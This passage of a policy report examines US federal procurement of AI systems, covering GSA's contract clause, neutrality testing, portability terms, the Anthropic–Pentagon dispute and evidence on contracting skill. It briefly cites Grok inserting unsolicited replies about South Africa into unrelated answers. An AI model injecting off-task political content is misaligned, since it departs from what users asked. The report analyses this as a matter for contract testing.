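The law firm Baker Botts warns in *GSA's New AI Clause* that, under the March draft, officials might treat a company's tests for bias between demographic groups as prohibited ideology. That would be perverse, since an agency must compare groups to find out whether a fraud score flags too many honest claimants from one of them. Removing DEI from the clause reduces the risk. An agency could remove most of the remaining risk by stating in the contract that measuring error rates by group is not ideological content.

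Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the removal of most of the wording with "Hallelujah". She told Will that the changes reflected how "unworkable" the requirement was, technically and contractually, but that the executive order limited how far GSA could go.

To end a contract for default, an agency has to show what the vendor promised and how the vendor broke that promise. "Neutral" has no agreed measure, so a judge would end up deciding whether a summary of welfare policy was fair. The stakes could be high, because Vought told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly misleads the government about something material can owe three times the government's losses.

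Truth and neutrality can conflict. If staff ask for the evidence that most benefit claims are fraudulent and then for the evidence that few are, a truthful assistant should not give equally strong answers. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), by Suyash Fulay and colleagues, found a related problem in reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. Reward models trained only to prefer true statements still tended to lean left, so a developer that worked hard on truthfulness could still fail a test of neutrality. The cause of the lean is unclear and may lie partly in the data.

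Vendors mostly objected to promising something they don't control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said integrators generally can't guarantee a model's neutrality. Will reported that Palantir objected to answering for other companies' models and called such systems "probabilistic", meaning they may answer the same question differently each time. According to Alston & Bird, complaints about the lack of objective standards had also come up before GSA's July listening session.

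These objections are convincing against a promise that no answer will ever be slanted, but weaker against a promise about averages. An integrator can choose between models, write the system prompt, and test the finished product before selling it, so it could reasonably promise that the gap on an agreed set of pairs will stay below 5 points, and price that promise like any other.

### What a fair test would cost

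An agency could make its slant test much fairer by publishing the method and keeping most of the questions secret, as it could with its 400 test letters. If it also published the list of topics, outsiders could check whether the test covers slant in both directions. Publishing costs little money, but it helps developers prepare for the test somewhat, and the agency would have to write new questions regularly.

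Fixed criteria would give officials less discretion. The contract could define "unsolicited ideological content" as a political opinion or subject that the user did not raise and that the answer does not need. This would clearly cover Grok's replies about South Africa but not an accurate letter about parental benefits for a same-sex couple. The agency could check 400 ordinary letters against this definition without deciding who is right about any political question. The narrow definition would miss subtler slant, such as a summary that always puts one side's arguments first, so the agency would still need paired prompts for policy work.

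The criteria should also allow for chance. If an agency tests an even-handed model every week and treats each statistically significant gap as a breach, it will wrongly accuse the vendor two or three times a year. Requiring a second significant result on fresh pairs before acting would reduce that to about once in eight years. The agency would find real problems a little later, but that delay seems reasonable when an accusation could end a contract.

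Independent graders are the most expensive protection. If two Democrats, two Republicans and two people with no party each read all 400 replies, at five minutes a reply and $60 an hour, one round would take 200 hours and cost $12,000. The agency could afford that once a year or after a major new version, but not every week. It could have a model grade the weekly tests and use the panel to check the model's grading.

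The panel would need a rule for when its graders disagree. Counting a reply as slanted only when graders from both parties say so would protect vendors from partisan complaints but miss slant that only one side notices. If graders from one party could fail a reply on their own, almost any answer about abortion might fail.

Someone also has to choose the graders. CAISI has the technical skill, but it is part of a department run by a presidential appointee. A university or research institute would be further from political control, though officials could still pick one whose views they liked. Several agencies could share the cost of a panel whose members serve fixed terms, so a new administration could not replace them all at once.

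None of this protects a vendor very much under the GSA clause alone, because the government can suspend use of a model at any time, without a failed test or a reason. A vendor that wants protection from political pressure should ask for an order that lets the agency suspend the model for slant only after the model fails the published criteria, and that requires the agency to give the vendor the failed examples and time to fix them. The agency could still suspend the model immediately for security faults or wrong benefit decisions.

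## Whether interoperability terms let an agency change vendors

An agency that suspends its assistant after a failed test has to find a replacement or wait for the vendor to fix the fault. If finding a replacement would take a year, the vendor has little reason to hurry. Supporters of interoperability terms argue that open formats and interfaces keep an agency free to leave, and that a vendor that knows this will take the agency's evaluations seriously.

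US agencies usually have the legal right to leave a vendor. The standard federal terms for commercial purchases let the government end a contract for its own convenience, as long as it pays for the work done and the vendor's reasonable costs of stopping. The obstacle is more often that the agency has no replacement to move to or can't take enough with it.

### What moves and what stays behind

Suppose the benefits agency wants to replace its letter-drafting assistant with a rival product. It can move its letters, logs and uploaded documents if the vendor exports them with their schema, which describes how the records are linked. Without the schema, the agency might receive 50,000 letters and a list of claims, with nothing to show which letter belongs to which claim.

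The system prompt is plain text, so copying it takes seconds. But staff wrote it to work around one model's weaknesses, and an instruction that stopped the old model from miscalculating overpayments may cause errors in the new one.

An agency that changes vendors usually cannot take the search index with it. To search the benefit rules by meaning, the assistant converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and looks for passages whose embeddings are similar to the question's. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a product that uses a different model has to convert every passage again. The computing costs very little, but someone has to check that the new search still finds the right rule.

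Fine-tuned weights normally stay with the vendor too, but the agency can train the new model on its old letters and corrected replies if it kept them.

An assistant's links to other systems are easier to move to a new vendor than they used to be, because many developers accept requests in the same format, often one that OpenAI introduced. Switching a program to another model may take a few changed lines of code. However, the format sets only how messages are structured, so models can still arrange their answers differently. If the claims system relies on the old assistant always putting the claim number on the first line, the link will break when the new assistant puts it somewhere else.

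No contract term can transfer a security approval from one vendor's system to another's. A federal agency has to authorise each system before using it. FedRAMP, a government-wide programme, lets agencies share the security assessment of a cloud product, but each agency still makes its own decision. Staff also have to change what they check. After a year, caseworkers know that the old assistant is weak on overpayments and check those letters closely, but the new one will have different weaknesses.

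The table puts invented costs on each item, with and without good terms on export and interfaces.

| Component | What the agency can take | Cost without terms | Cost with terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, logs and schema | Everything, if the export keeps the links | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| System prompt | The text, but it needs new tests | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Search index | The documents only | $5,000 | $5,000 |
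| Fine-tuned weights | The training examples only | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Links to other systems | The parts that use a documented interface | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Security approval | Nothing | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Staff habits | Nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | | $95,000 | $65,000 |

Now suppose the rival gets 96% of the test letters right, compared with 94% for the present assistant, and charges the same price. The agency would have 1,000 fewer wrong letters a year out of 50,000. If each wrong letter costs $40 to correct, it would save $40,000 a year, or $80,000 over the two years it still expects to need the assistant. Without the terms, the agency would still lose money by switching, and the vendor can work that out too. With them, the agency would come out $15,000 ahead, so the vendor has a reason to fix the fault.

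The second claim holds narrowly in this case. If the rival were one percentage point better instead of two, switching would save the agency $40,000, and it should stay even with good terms. About two-thirds of the cost of leaving remains regardless of the contract's terms on formats. The agency can reduce some of that cost by getting a second product through security approval before it needs one. Zava recommends this kind of "warm fallback" and would also compare the two models' response times and cost per completed task. A model with cheaper tokens can cost more if it needs several attempts at each letter.

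### The export terms in the GSA clause

GSA's March draft had ambitious portability terms. It required the vendor to use open, standard formats and interfaces for outputs, custom work and the AI system itself. The vendor also had to provide tools to export all government data in a format such as JSON or XML, two common ways of storing structured data as text. The export had to include the schema and be complete enough for another system to reconstruct the records and the relationships between them.

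That export standard is excellent because an agency can test it by loading last month's export into an empty database and checking that each letter is still linked to the right claim. Another part of the draft was much harder to meet. It barred proprietary technologies that "create vendor dependencies", which, read literally, would rule out closed models. As with ownership, an agency could have negotiated these terms away in an individual order.

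The June draft required less of vendors. According to Alston & Bird, they had to support export in open or standard machine-readable formats through documented interfaces. They could not impose formats or restrictions that "materially impair" the government's ability to retrieve its data or move it to another service. These terms protected government data but no longer required open formats for custom work, so an agency that wants to keep a workflow the vendor built for it should name that workflow in the order.

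None of the changes Will reported in the final text concerns export. But *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the final definition of outputs excludes Background Data. The agency therefore probably can't take the vendor's library of plain-English paragraphs to a new vendor, whose assistant may write noticeably worse letters until staff replace those paragraphs.

The vendor's duty to delete data at closeout extends to "embeddings, indexes, and caches", as Zava quotes the clause. Losing the index does little harm if the agency already has the underlying documents. If it doesn't, the vendor may destroy the only organised copy. The agency should tell the vendor in writing not to delete anything until the new system has loaded the export and passed its tests. Zava also recommends agreeing on the format of the deletion record before signing, so that the record covers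 indexes as well as uploaded files.

### What lock-in costs

Even if one vendor's contract has good export terms, another vendor's licences can make it harder to switch. In *Cloud Computing* (2024), GAO asked six federal agencies about restrictive software licences, meaning terms that limit or penalise the use of a product in the cloud. Officials at five of them described harm. Some vendors made agencies buy licences again to use software in the cloud, or charged more if the software ran on a competitor's cloud. An agency could have every record in an open format and still pay more for its database software after changing cloud providers. None of the six had guidance that fully covered how to identify and reduce the problem, and GAO could not determine the total cost.

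The best evidence that lock-in affects federal buyers comes from a 1993 study of agencies' mainframe computer purchases by the economist Shane Greenstein. He found that agencies tended to buy again from their existing vendor, even after he allowed for other reasons why the two might suit each other. Incompatibility between the old machines and a rival's also affected the choice. The study fairly directly supports the claim that interoperability makes it easier to change vendors. It did not measure how much money agencies lost to lock-in.

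The evidence for monetary estimates is weaker. In 2013 the European Commission estimated that lock-in cost public bodies in the EU €1.1 billion a year. It relied on research that linked a doubling in the number of bidders to prices about 9% lower. The Kang and Miller study of American IT contracts found much smaller gains from extra bidders, so the Commission's figure could easily be too high. But the figure leaves out the harm from staying with a poor system, such as incorrect letters, which could be larger than any saving on price.

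Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reported in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers, public and private, switched provider each year. Low switching can mean that customers are satisfied, but the CMA also found technical and commercial barriers. As an illustration, it calculated that prices just 5% too high would cost customers about £500 million a year, based on UK spending of about £10.5 billion in 2024.

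### Modular weapons

The US Defense Department has the longest experience with a legal duty to buy replaceable parts. It had already had aircraft it couldn't repair, and learned from them that technical data are expensive to buy late. Congress required major weapons programmes that reached certain approval stages after 1 January 2019 to use a modular open systems approach "to the maximum extent practicable". Under this approach, engineers divide the system into major components and connect them through defined interfaces, which follow widely accepted standards where suitable ones exist. The military can then replace a radar, for example, without redesigning the aircraft or asking its maker for permission.

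A 2021 law extended the approach to more programmes and required vendors to deliver machine-readable definitions of the interfaces, including the rules for passing values between components. AI buyers might copy this requirement. A competitor needs these definitions to build a replacement, but they reveal little about how the original component works.

GAO examined 20 programmes in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025). Fourteen reported using the approach to at least some extent, while others cited the extra time and cost of the design work. Most left some of the main elements out of their planning documents. None had formally analysed whether the benefits would exceed the costs, partly because the department's policy did not clearly require it. So six years after the duty began, the department could not show what it had saved.

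The usual example of success is the Navy's submarine sonar. From the late 1990s the Navy replaced closed, purpose-built equipment with commercial processors and separately updatable software, and for years it upgraded both on a regular cycle. Supporters credit the programme with large savings, though they compare its costs with what the old approach might have cost. The Navy also had reason to use the interfaces constantly, because commercial processors quickly went out of date. A programme that pays for modular design but never replaces a module gains, at best, the option to replace one later.

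Radar is a good comparison for how an AI model connects to other systems, but a poor one for how the model behaves. Engineers can specify the power, weight and signals of a replacement radar. A replacement language model can accept the same requests and return replies in the same format, yet give claimants different advice. The agency therefore has to use its test letters, rather than a specification, to set the requirements for the model's behaviour.

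### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using a leading vendor's models, which tested how quickly they could switch.

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already in use on the military's classified networks when the Pentagon pressed for permission to use it for "all lawful purposes" (quoted by Burr & Forman). Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

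That day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems, and said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said that it, too, ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

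Pentagon officials objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. They argued that commanders could not depend on a vendor that might restrict or disable its product during an operation. They said they had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement.

Anthropic replied that today's models are not reliable enough to choose targets without a person, and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. It told the court that it could not switch off or alter Claude once it was running on the classified networks. In March it sued, calling the government's measures an "unlawful campaign of retaliation", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

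Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to Huamani, Lin found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin called the designation unlawful retaliation.

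The order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another vendor, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. Either side may refuse the other's terms, but the government broke the law by using powers outside the contract to punish the vendor for refusing.

Lin's ruling did not end the litigation, because the Pentagon had also relied on a second procurement law, and challenges under that law go to the federal appeals court in Washington. According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), that court declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, which was still pending when Lin ruled. Huamani expected the government to fight Lin's decision too. Meanwhile, civilian agencies resumed buying from Anthropic, and GSA signed its new agreement with the company in October.

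### How quickly agencies replaced Claude

Agencies switched fastest where staff used a chat window that could run on several models. GSA removed Anthropic from its USAi platform at once, and the other companies' models stayed available. Reuters reported that within days the State Department had moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Most military staff on unclassified networks had nothing to replace, because the Pentagon's chat platform, GenAI.mil, offered other companies' models but not Claude.

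Switching quickly had drawbacks, though it is hard to say how serious they were. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 almost a year earlier, so the State Department may have accepted a weaker model to meet the order. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) pointed its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini in March, but by October it was arranging the no-bid contract to keep Claude running. Either the substitutes were worse for its work or staff preferred what they knew. Either would be a drawback of switching that an export clause would not have reduced.

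Systems with Claude built into them were much harder to change. The Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove it, with exemptions for critical work that had no workable alternative. Reuters reported that Palantir's software for the Maven targeting programme relied on prompts and workflows built around Claude, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Some Pentagon staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of the president's order to stop using it.

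The injunctions removed much of the pressure to finish, so nobody knows how long a complete replacement would have taken. The difference between days for a chatbot and months for an embedded system is still consistent with the table of hypothetical costs, where most of the expense came from testing, integration, approvals and staff habits. Platforms that offered several models made switching easier because agencies had already approved the alternatives and staff already knew the interface.

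The dispute also suggests that freedom to leave does not always give a buyer influence. The Pentagon threatened to leave and had other vendors ready, but still did not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic. A company with many other customers can decide to give up a contract rather than accept its conditions. The threat should work better in a disagreement about overpayment letters, where a vendor can give way without abandoning a principle. Every agency had to replace Claude even though it had not failed any agency's tests, so portability is useful even to an agency that is happy with its vendor.

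### The European Union's switching rules

American agencies have to negotiate for most of these terms, but EU law now gives customers of cloud services many of them automatically. The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers public bodies as well as companies. Its category of "data processing services" includes most software that a vendor runs on its own servers, so a hosted letter-drafting assistant would probably qualify.

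A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave. It then has 30 days to help complete the move while keeping the service running. If that is technically impossible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days and can take up to seven months. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data before the provider erases it. A European benefits agency could therefore expect to complete the move in about three months in a simple case and nine in a difficult one, and it can extend the transition once.

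The Act sets different technical duties for different services. A company that rents out basic computing power must take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results from the new provider. Sellers of finished software have a lighter duty, which is to offer open interfaces free of charge and, where no official standard applies, export data in a common machine-readable format. An assistant normally falls into the lighter group, so nobody is required to ensure that the new assistant writes letters as well as the old one did.

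Providers may withhold material protected by their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets, which would normally include a fine-tuned version of a closed model. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from several of the duties, including the coming ban on switching charges. This exemption matters to governments because they buy a lot of custom work. The provider must tell the customer about the exemption before the contract is signed, and a public body told of it should write the missing terms into its contract.

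Until 12 January 2027, a provider can charge a departing customer for switching, but only enough to cover the provider's own costs. After that date, it can't charge for switching at all. The ban doesn't cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a public body that signs for five years to get a discount may be able to transfer its data for free and still owe a large sum if it leaves in the second year.

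The Act's clearest early effect is on price. In January 2024, on the day the Act entered into force, Google stopped charging customers worldwide to take their data when they left. Amazon and Microsoft did the same in March. The CMA was investigating these fees at the time, so the Act was probably only part of the reason. The fees may also have mattered less than they seemed to in the debate over them. Amazon said that more than 90% of its customers already paid nothing to move data out, because they stayed within a free monthly allowance.

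It is harder to tell whether more customers switch. The CMA's figure of under 1% a year mostly describes the period before the Act applied, and a public body with a five-year contract may not consider leaving until 2028 or later. The European Commission has proposed lighter duties for custom-made services and small providers under older contracts.

A US agency could copy the Act's timetable into an order without waiting for Congress: two months' notice, 30 days of help with the move, and another 30 days to collect anything it missed. It should also require a trial export every year, which the Act does not. The agency would load the records into an empty system and run the 400 test letters through a rival's model to learn what leaving involves while the vendor still wants the contract renewed.

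## Whether skilled buyers get better contracts

A trial export is useful only if someone on the agency's staff can load the records and judge the result. Some people think almost every contract term depends on capable staff in this way. They would improve a government's contracting capacity, meaning the staff, skill, time and tools it has to write, award and enforce contracts, before putting much effort into better clauses.

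### The case for putting skill first

Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the non-profit Code for America and was deputy US chief technology officer under President Obama, is the best-known advocate of this view. In *Recoding America* (2023), she argues that governments have contracted out so much technical work that they often lack people who can decide what a system should do or judge whether the system does it.

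One of Pahlka's examples is the ground software for new GPS satellites, a US Air Force programme that ran years late and billions of dollars over budget. The design included a component for passing messages between programs, which slowed the system down. Officials wrongly believed that federal law required this component, because each level had interpreted the guidance from above more strictly until a suggestion became a requirement. A more detailed contract would not have helped, since the mistake was already in the requirements and the programme needed someone who knew enough to question it.

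Pahlka doesn't think hiring more people is enough. In 2020 she helped lead a team that California's governor appointed to deal with a backlog of unemployment claims. The state had hired thousands of extra workers, but they couldn't handle the difficult claims, and experienced staff lost time training them.

These are stories about failures, so they can't show how often skilled staff rescue a badly worded contract. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) examined two checklists for public buyers of AI, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum, and spoke to officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They concluded that a checklist can remind an expert what to examine but can't replace the expert.

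For instance, the Canadian checklist requires tests for "unintended data biases". Suppose the vendor of the fraud score reports that it is 95% accurate for both groups of claimants, and 5% of claims in each group are fraudulent. A generalist might well accept that result. An expert would ask what errors make up the other 5%, because the system could reach 95% by missing every fraudulent claim from group A and wrongly flagging one in 19 honest claims from group B.

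A Harvard research group also looked for ways to comply with the Forum's checklist while defeating its purpose. Most involved reading a requirement narrowly. A vendor could say its model was too complex to explain, and a buyer without technical knowledge might not know that a simpler model can often be as accurate. A vendor selling a tool to decide who gets a vaccine first could report the age, sex and race of the patients in its training data, but not how many had weak immune systems.

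Some purchases never went through the checklist. One city's parking study, which used cameras and AI in a heavily policed neighbourhood, cost too little to trigger the full purchasing process. Another government bought a system for managing welfare cases as ordinary software, then found that it used AI to decide the order in which caseworkers saw claims. Even where a government had a team of experts, the team struggled to persuade agencies to ask for its help.

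Zick and colleagues show convincingly how a checklist can fail, but not how often. They did not compare purchases made with and without an expert. The Harvard group imagined what vendors might do rather than observing what they did.

### Why contracts have gaps

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation that might arise. A contract for printer paper can be nearly complete, but a three-year contract for the benefits agency's letter-drafting assistant cannot, because nobody knows how benefit law will change, when the developer will retire the model or what new faults will appear. The parties leave other gaps deliberately, because a term may cost more to negotiate than it is worth, or because the agency may want something a court could not easily judge, such as a sympathetic tone.

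A contracting officer's time therefore affects what goes into the contract. In a simple version of the economic argument, it is worth writing a term for an event if:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the event happens, L is the cost of resolving it later without a term, and c is the cost of writing the term now. Suppose L is $20,000 and each term takes a day of the officer's time, worth $1,000. The officer should cover any event with more than a 5% chance. If other work piles up and a day of the officer's time becomes worth $2,000, the threshold rises to 10%. The officer would then no longer cover ten independent events with an 8% chance each, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is 57%.

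When a contract has to be changed after award, the agency must negotiate with a vendor that no longer faces rival bidders. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that adapting construction contracts after award cost 8 to 14% of the winning bid.

Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) explains that contract types differ in how they divide the risk of higher costs between the government and the vendor. Under a fixed price, the vendor bears most of that risk, so it will probably ask for more money whenever the agency wants something the contract did not cover. If the government reimburses the vendor's costs, changes are easier to agree on, but the vendor has less reason to save money. An officer who expects many changes may reasonably prefer to reimburse costs.

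Skill matters as much after the contract is awarded as before, because someone has to deal with whatever the contract left out. The agency needs staff who can notice a problem, prove it to the vendor and estimate what a repair should cost. Someone also has to use the rights that the contract does include, as the Post Office's neglect of Horizon's records showed.

### Busy officers and rushed projects

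*Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms* (Warren and Huff, 2012) tested whether busy officers write worse contracts. Its main sample was about 150,000 contracts from 85 US civilian purchasing offices between 2000 and 2010. The study used changes in staffing that followed retirements, because offices with difficult purchases tend to hire more officers, which would make a direct comparison of well-staffed and understaffed offices misleading. Pension rules largely determine when federal employees retire, so a wave of retirements can leave an office short of staff for reasons unrelated to what it is buying.

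They estimated that 10% more contracting officers would have these effects:

- The share of contracts open to all bidders would rise by about 4 percentage points, from about 40%.
- The share of service contracts that later needed a substantive change would fall by about 2.5 points, from 43%.
- The share of contracts that the government terminated would fall by about 0.4 points, from just under 1%.

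Offices with more experienced officers did better in similar ways. The estimated savings of 2 to 4% in total spending per contract are less certain, because the estimates that rely on retirements are too imprecise to rule out no saving. The result for changes to service contracts is also only weakly significant. Staff might also have retired because their agency's work was becoming harder. Warren and Huff checked that retirements were not closely related to the number of contracts, but they couldn't fully check how difficult those contracts were.

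A separate analysis of 4.6 million military contracts gave broadly similar results, except that busy military contracting officers used more fixed-price contracts while busy civilian ones used fewer. *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms* (Warren, 2014), the published article on the civilian contracts, also concludes that heavier workloads reduce competition and increase renegotiation and costs.

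The federal budget calendar makes the workload worse. Agencies generally have to commit each year's money by 30 September or lose it. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that contract spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. A former purchasing officer on the West Coast told them that someone called at 9 p.m. every 30 September, just after the year ended on the East Coast, to ask if the officer could spend anything in the three hours left.

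Liebman and Mahoney then examined 686 major federal technology projects, worth $130 billion in total. The government rated each one from 0 to 10, based on its cost, its schedule and the view of the agency's chief information officer. Projects that started in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, depending on the method of calculation.

The size of the problem depends heavily on whether projects are weighted by the money committed to them. Projects rated in the bottom two of five bands received 48.7% of the money committed in the last week of the year, compared with 8.6% during the rest of the year. If every project counts equally, the figures are 10.6% and 5.7%, so large projects account for much of the difference. The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017) gives figures from the published version of the study, in which 25.79%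 of last-week projects and 3.04% of others had the two lowest scores.

Of these studies, this one is closest to the purchase of an AI system, but it can't separate two explanations. Agencies may fund weaker ideas when money is about to expire, or they may fund good ideas but have no time to write proper contracts. Only the second explanation concerns contracting capacity. The Department of Justice, which can carry unused technology money into the next year, had no drop in quality in the last week of the fiscal year. But carrying money over would help with both problems, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right. Liebman and Mahoney also caution that it comes from one agency and a small number of contracts.

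An agency that can't change the budget calendar can still prepare early. If the benefits agency thinks it may have money for an assistant in September, it can write its test letters and contract terms in June.

### Competent offices and effective buyers

Decarolis and colleagues examined 122,533 US federal contracts for services and construction from 2010 to 2015. They measured the competence of 96 bureaus (units within larger agencies) using a survey in which federal employees rated the quality of their own unit's work.

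In a simple comparison, contracts at the two agencies rated most competent, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ran over time and budget more than those at the two rated least competent, the Justice Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The likely reason is that NASA buys more difficult things.

To get around this, Decarolis and colleagues used the deaths of employees, particularly relatively young and well-paid office staff, whose deaths would rarely be expected. Bureaus that had lost such a person had lower competence ratings and worse contract outcomes. From this the researchers estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in a bureau's competence, a fairly large but realistic improvement, would cut days of delay by 23%, cost overruns by 29% and the number of renegotiations by roughly half.

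If every bureau had been as competent as one of NASA's research centres, which ranked near the top tenth, overruns would have been $14.7 billion lower over the six years, or about a third of the sample's total.

The main doubt is about how the study defines and measures competence. Employees rated their own units, and most of them did not work on contracts. A death could also delay a contract simply because the person who died was managing it. Decarolis and colleagues count how well an office copes with such a loss as part of competence, so their result covers much more than knowledge of purchasing.

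Their further analysis suggests that cooperation within the office matters more than individual skills, though this evidence is weaker than the main result. The finding fits what officials told Zick and colleagues about expert teams that agencies didn't consult. A benefits agency may gain very little from hiring one good data scientist who works apart from everyone else.

Better evidence on individual buyers comes from Russia. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) analysed 16 million public purchases of ordinary goods. They used the contract text to group nearly identical items, then compared the prices that different buyers paid. Many purchasing officers worked for several organisations, such as schools and hospitals, and many organisations used several officers, so the researchers could see how prices changed when an organisation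 switched officers.

Officers and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, with about half due to each. Bringing the worst quarter up to the level of the 75th percentile would have saved about 12% of spending, or $10 billion a year. Buyers who paid less also tended to have fewer delays and other problems.

The differences are large for such simple purchases, and skill might matter even more when buying an AI system. But the study can't show that skill matters more than wording, because it compared purchases made through the same kind of electronic auction under the same national law. The rules were too similar for differences between them to explain much of the variation in prices.

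### The same rule in different hands

Best and colleagues also studied a change in Russia's procurement rules. For certain goods and parts of each year, the government paid winning bidders only 85% of their bid if they offered foreign-made products. The most effective quarter of buyers saved 0.7% under this rule, and some of them paid more than before. The least effective quarter saved 12%. Those buyers had previously attracted few bidders, and the researchers think they saved more because the rule encouraged more local companies to compete.

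The Russian rule made up for some of the buyers' weakness, which suggests that skill doesn't always come first. A standard AI clause could do something similar, since it probably helps inexperienced and busy officers most. But a testing right has no effect until someone runs the tests, whereas the Russian rule worked automatically once it was in the auction.

Rules can also stop capable buyers from using their judgement. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan. A separate audit office had to approve the paperwork before the government paid a vendor, and it could delay payment by demanding more documents. The officers said that incomplete paperwork would damage their careers more often than overpaying would.

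The researchers randomly assigned officers to four groups. One group got more autonomy, with about $1,000 in cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents auditors could demand. Another could win bonuses of between half a month's and two months' salary for getting good value. A third group got both, and the fourth carried on as before.

Autonomy cut prices by 9% without reducing quality. Bonuses alone cut them by 3%, which could have been due to chance. Both effects varied widely between audit offices. Where auditors approved payments promptly, autonomy made no difference and bonuses cut prices by about 6%. Where auditors held up many payments until the end of the year, autonomy cut prices by as much as 20% and bonuses had no effect, since officers had little control over the price.

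The officers bought goods such as paper, pens and cleaning products, so anyone could check whether they had received what they paid for. The approvals that slow down an AI purchase include privacy and security reviews, which may catch faults that the buyer missed. The experiment doesn't justify removing those reviews. A closer parallel would be to give reviewers a fixed list of questions and a deadline, and let the contracting officer decide the rest. VoxDev's *Autonomy* recommends combining greater freedom with rigorous audits after the purchase, which for an AI system would have to include testing it in use.

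### Would a skilled buyer notice a faulty system?

Most of these studies measured prices, delays, overruns or changes to the contract, and none measured whether buyers can detect a faulty or biased system. An assistant delivered on time and on budget would count as a success in the American data even if it left the appeal deadline out of every letter.

Some of the measures could count good work as failure. If the benefits agency discovers the missing deadline and pays the integrator $15,000 to add a check for it, officials might record the change as a renegotiation and a cost overrun, whereas a less attentive agency would have neither on its record. Renegotiation may still be a fair sign of trouble across thousands of building and service contracts, but it is a poor way to judge one agency's oversight of an AI system.

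The technology ratings that Liebman and Mahoney used come closest to measuring whether a system works, because chief information officers had to judge the risk that a project would miss its goals. But a system could meet its goals overall and still fail one group of claimants.

All of the data also predate the widespread use of language models, which could change how much a contracting officer can do. In the example above, suppose a model drafts each term and the officer needs only two hours to check and negotiate it. The cost per term falls from $1,000 to $250, so it becomes worth covering any event with more than a 1.25% chance of happening. A model could also help a generalist question a vendor's answers to a checklist, though vendors can use the same models to write more plausible answers. Neither use would help an agency notice that a letter misstates the agency's own rules, unless staff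 supplied those rules and checked the results.

Governments could test the skill-first view fairly cheaply. GSA could give purchasing teams the same benefits assistant with a planted fault, such as an outdated earnings limit, and randomly assign an AI expert to half of them. If 40% of teams without an expert and 70% of teams with one found the fault, a trial with 42 teams in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GSA could also vary the contract, giving some teams a full right to test the system and others only the vendor's documents. With enough teams, this would show whether the expert or the testing right made more difference, and whether either helped much without the other.

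## How much contracting and technical skill governments have

A trial of that size could need as many as 42 AI experts, and federal agencies already have too few for their actual purchases. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed for its April 2026 report said that access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers was a problem.

The 44 contracts and agreements in the report date from September 2018 to February 2025. The Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) each made four of the 13 purchases, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) made three and GSA made two. GAO also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department. It grouped officials' comments into six problems and kept only those that came up at all five agencies. The list therefore shows that the problems are common, but it doesn't show which does the most damage.

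### Six shared problems

VA staff buying a system to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing between vendors because they had too little technical help. Staff at DHS's cybersecurity agency rely on specialists to check a vendor's work on detecting network intrusions, but they had trouble getting access to data scientists and security experts and reported purchasing delays.

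**Data rights.** Lawyers, programme managers and contracting staff for Maven, the military targeting programme, met for two days to work out which rights to buy. Afterwards, officials still wanted more training on intellectual property clauses. Few AI purchases get that much attention, so other buyers probably understand the clauses less well.

VA leaders said an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted about 14 months, so an agency that chose a model at the start of a two-year process might have to choose another before signing the contract.

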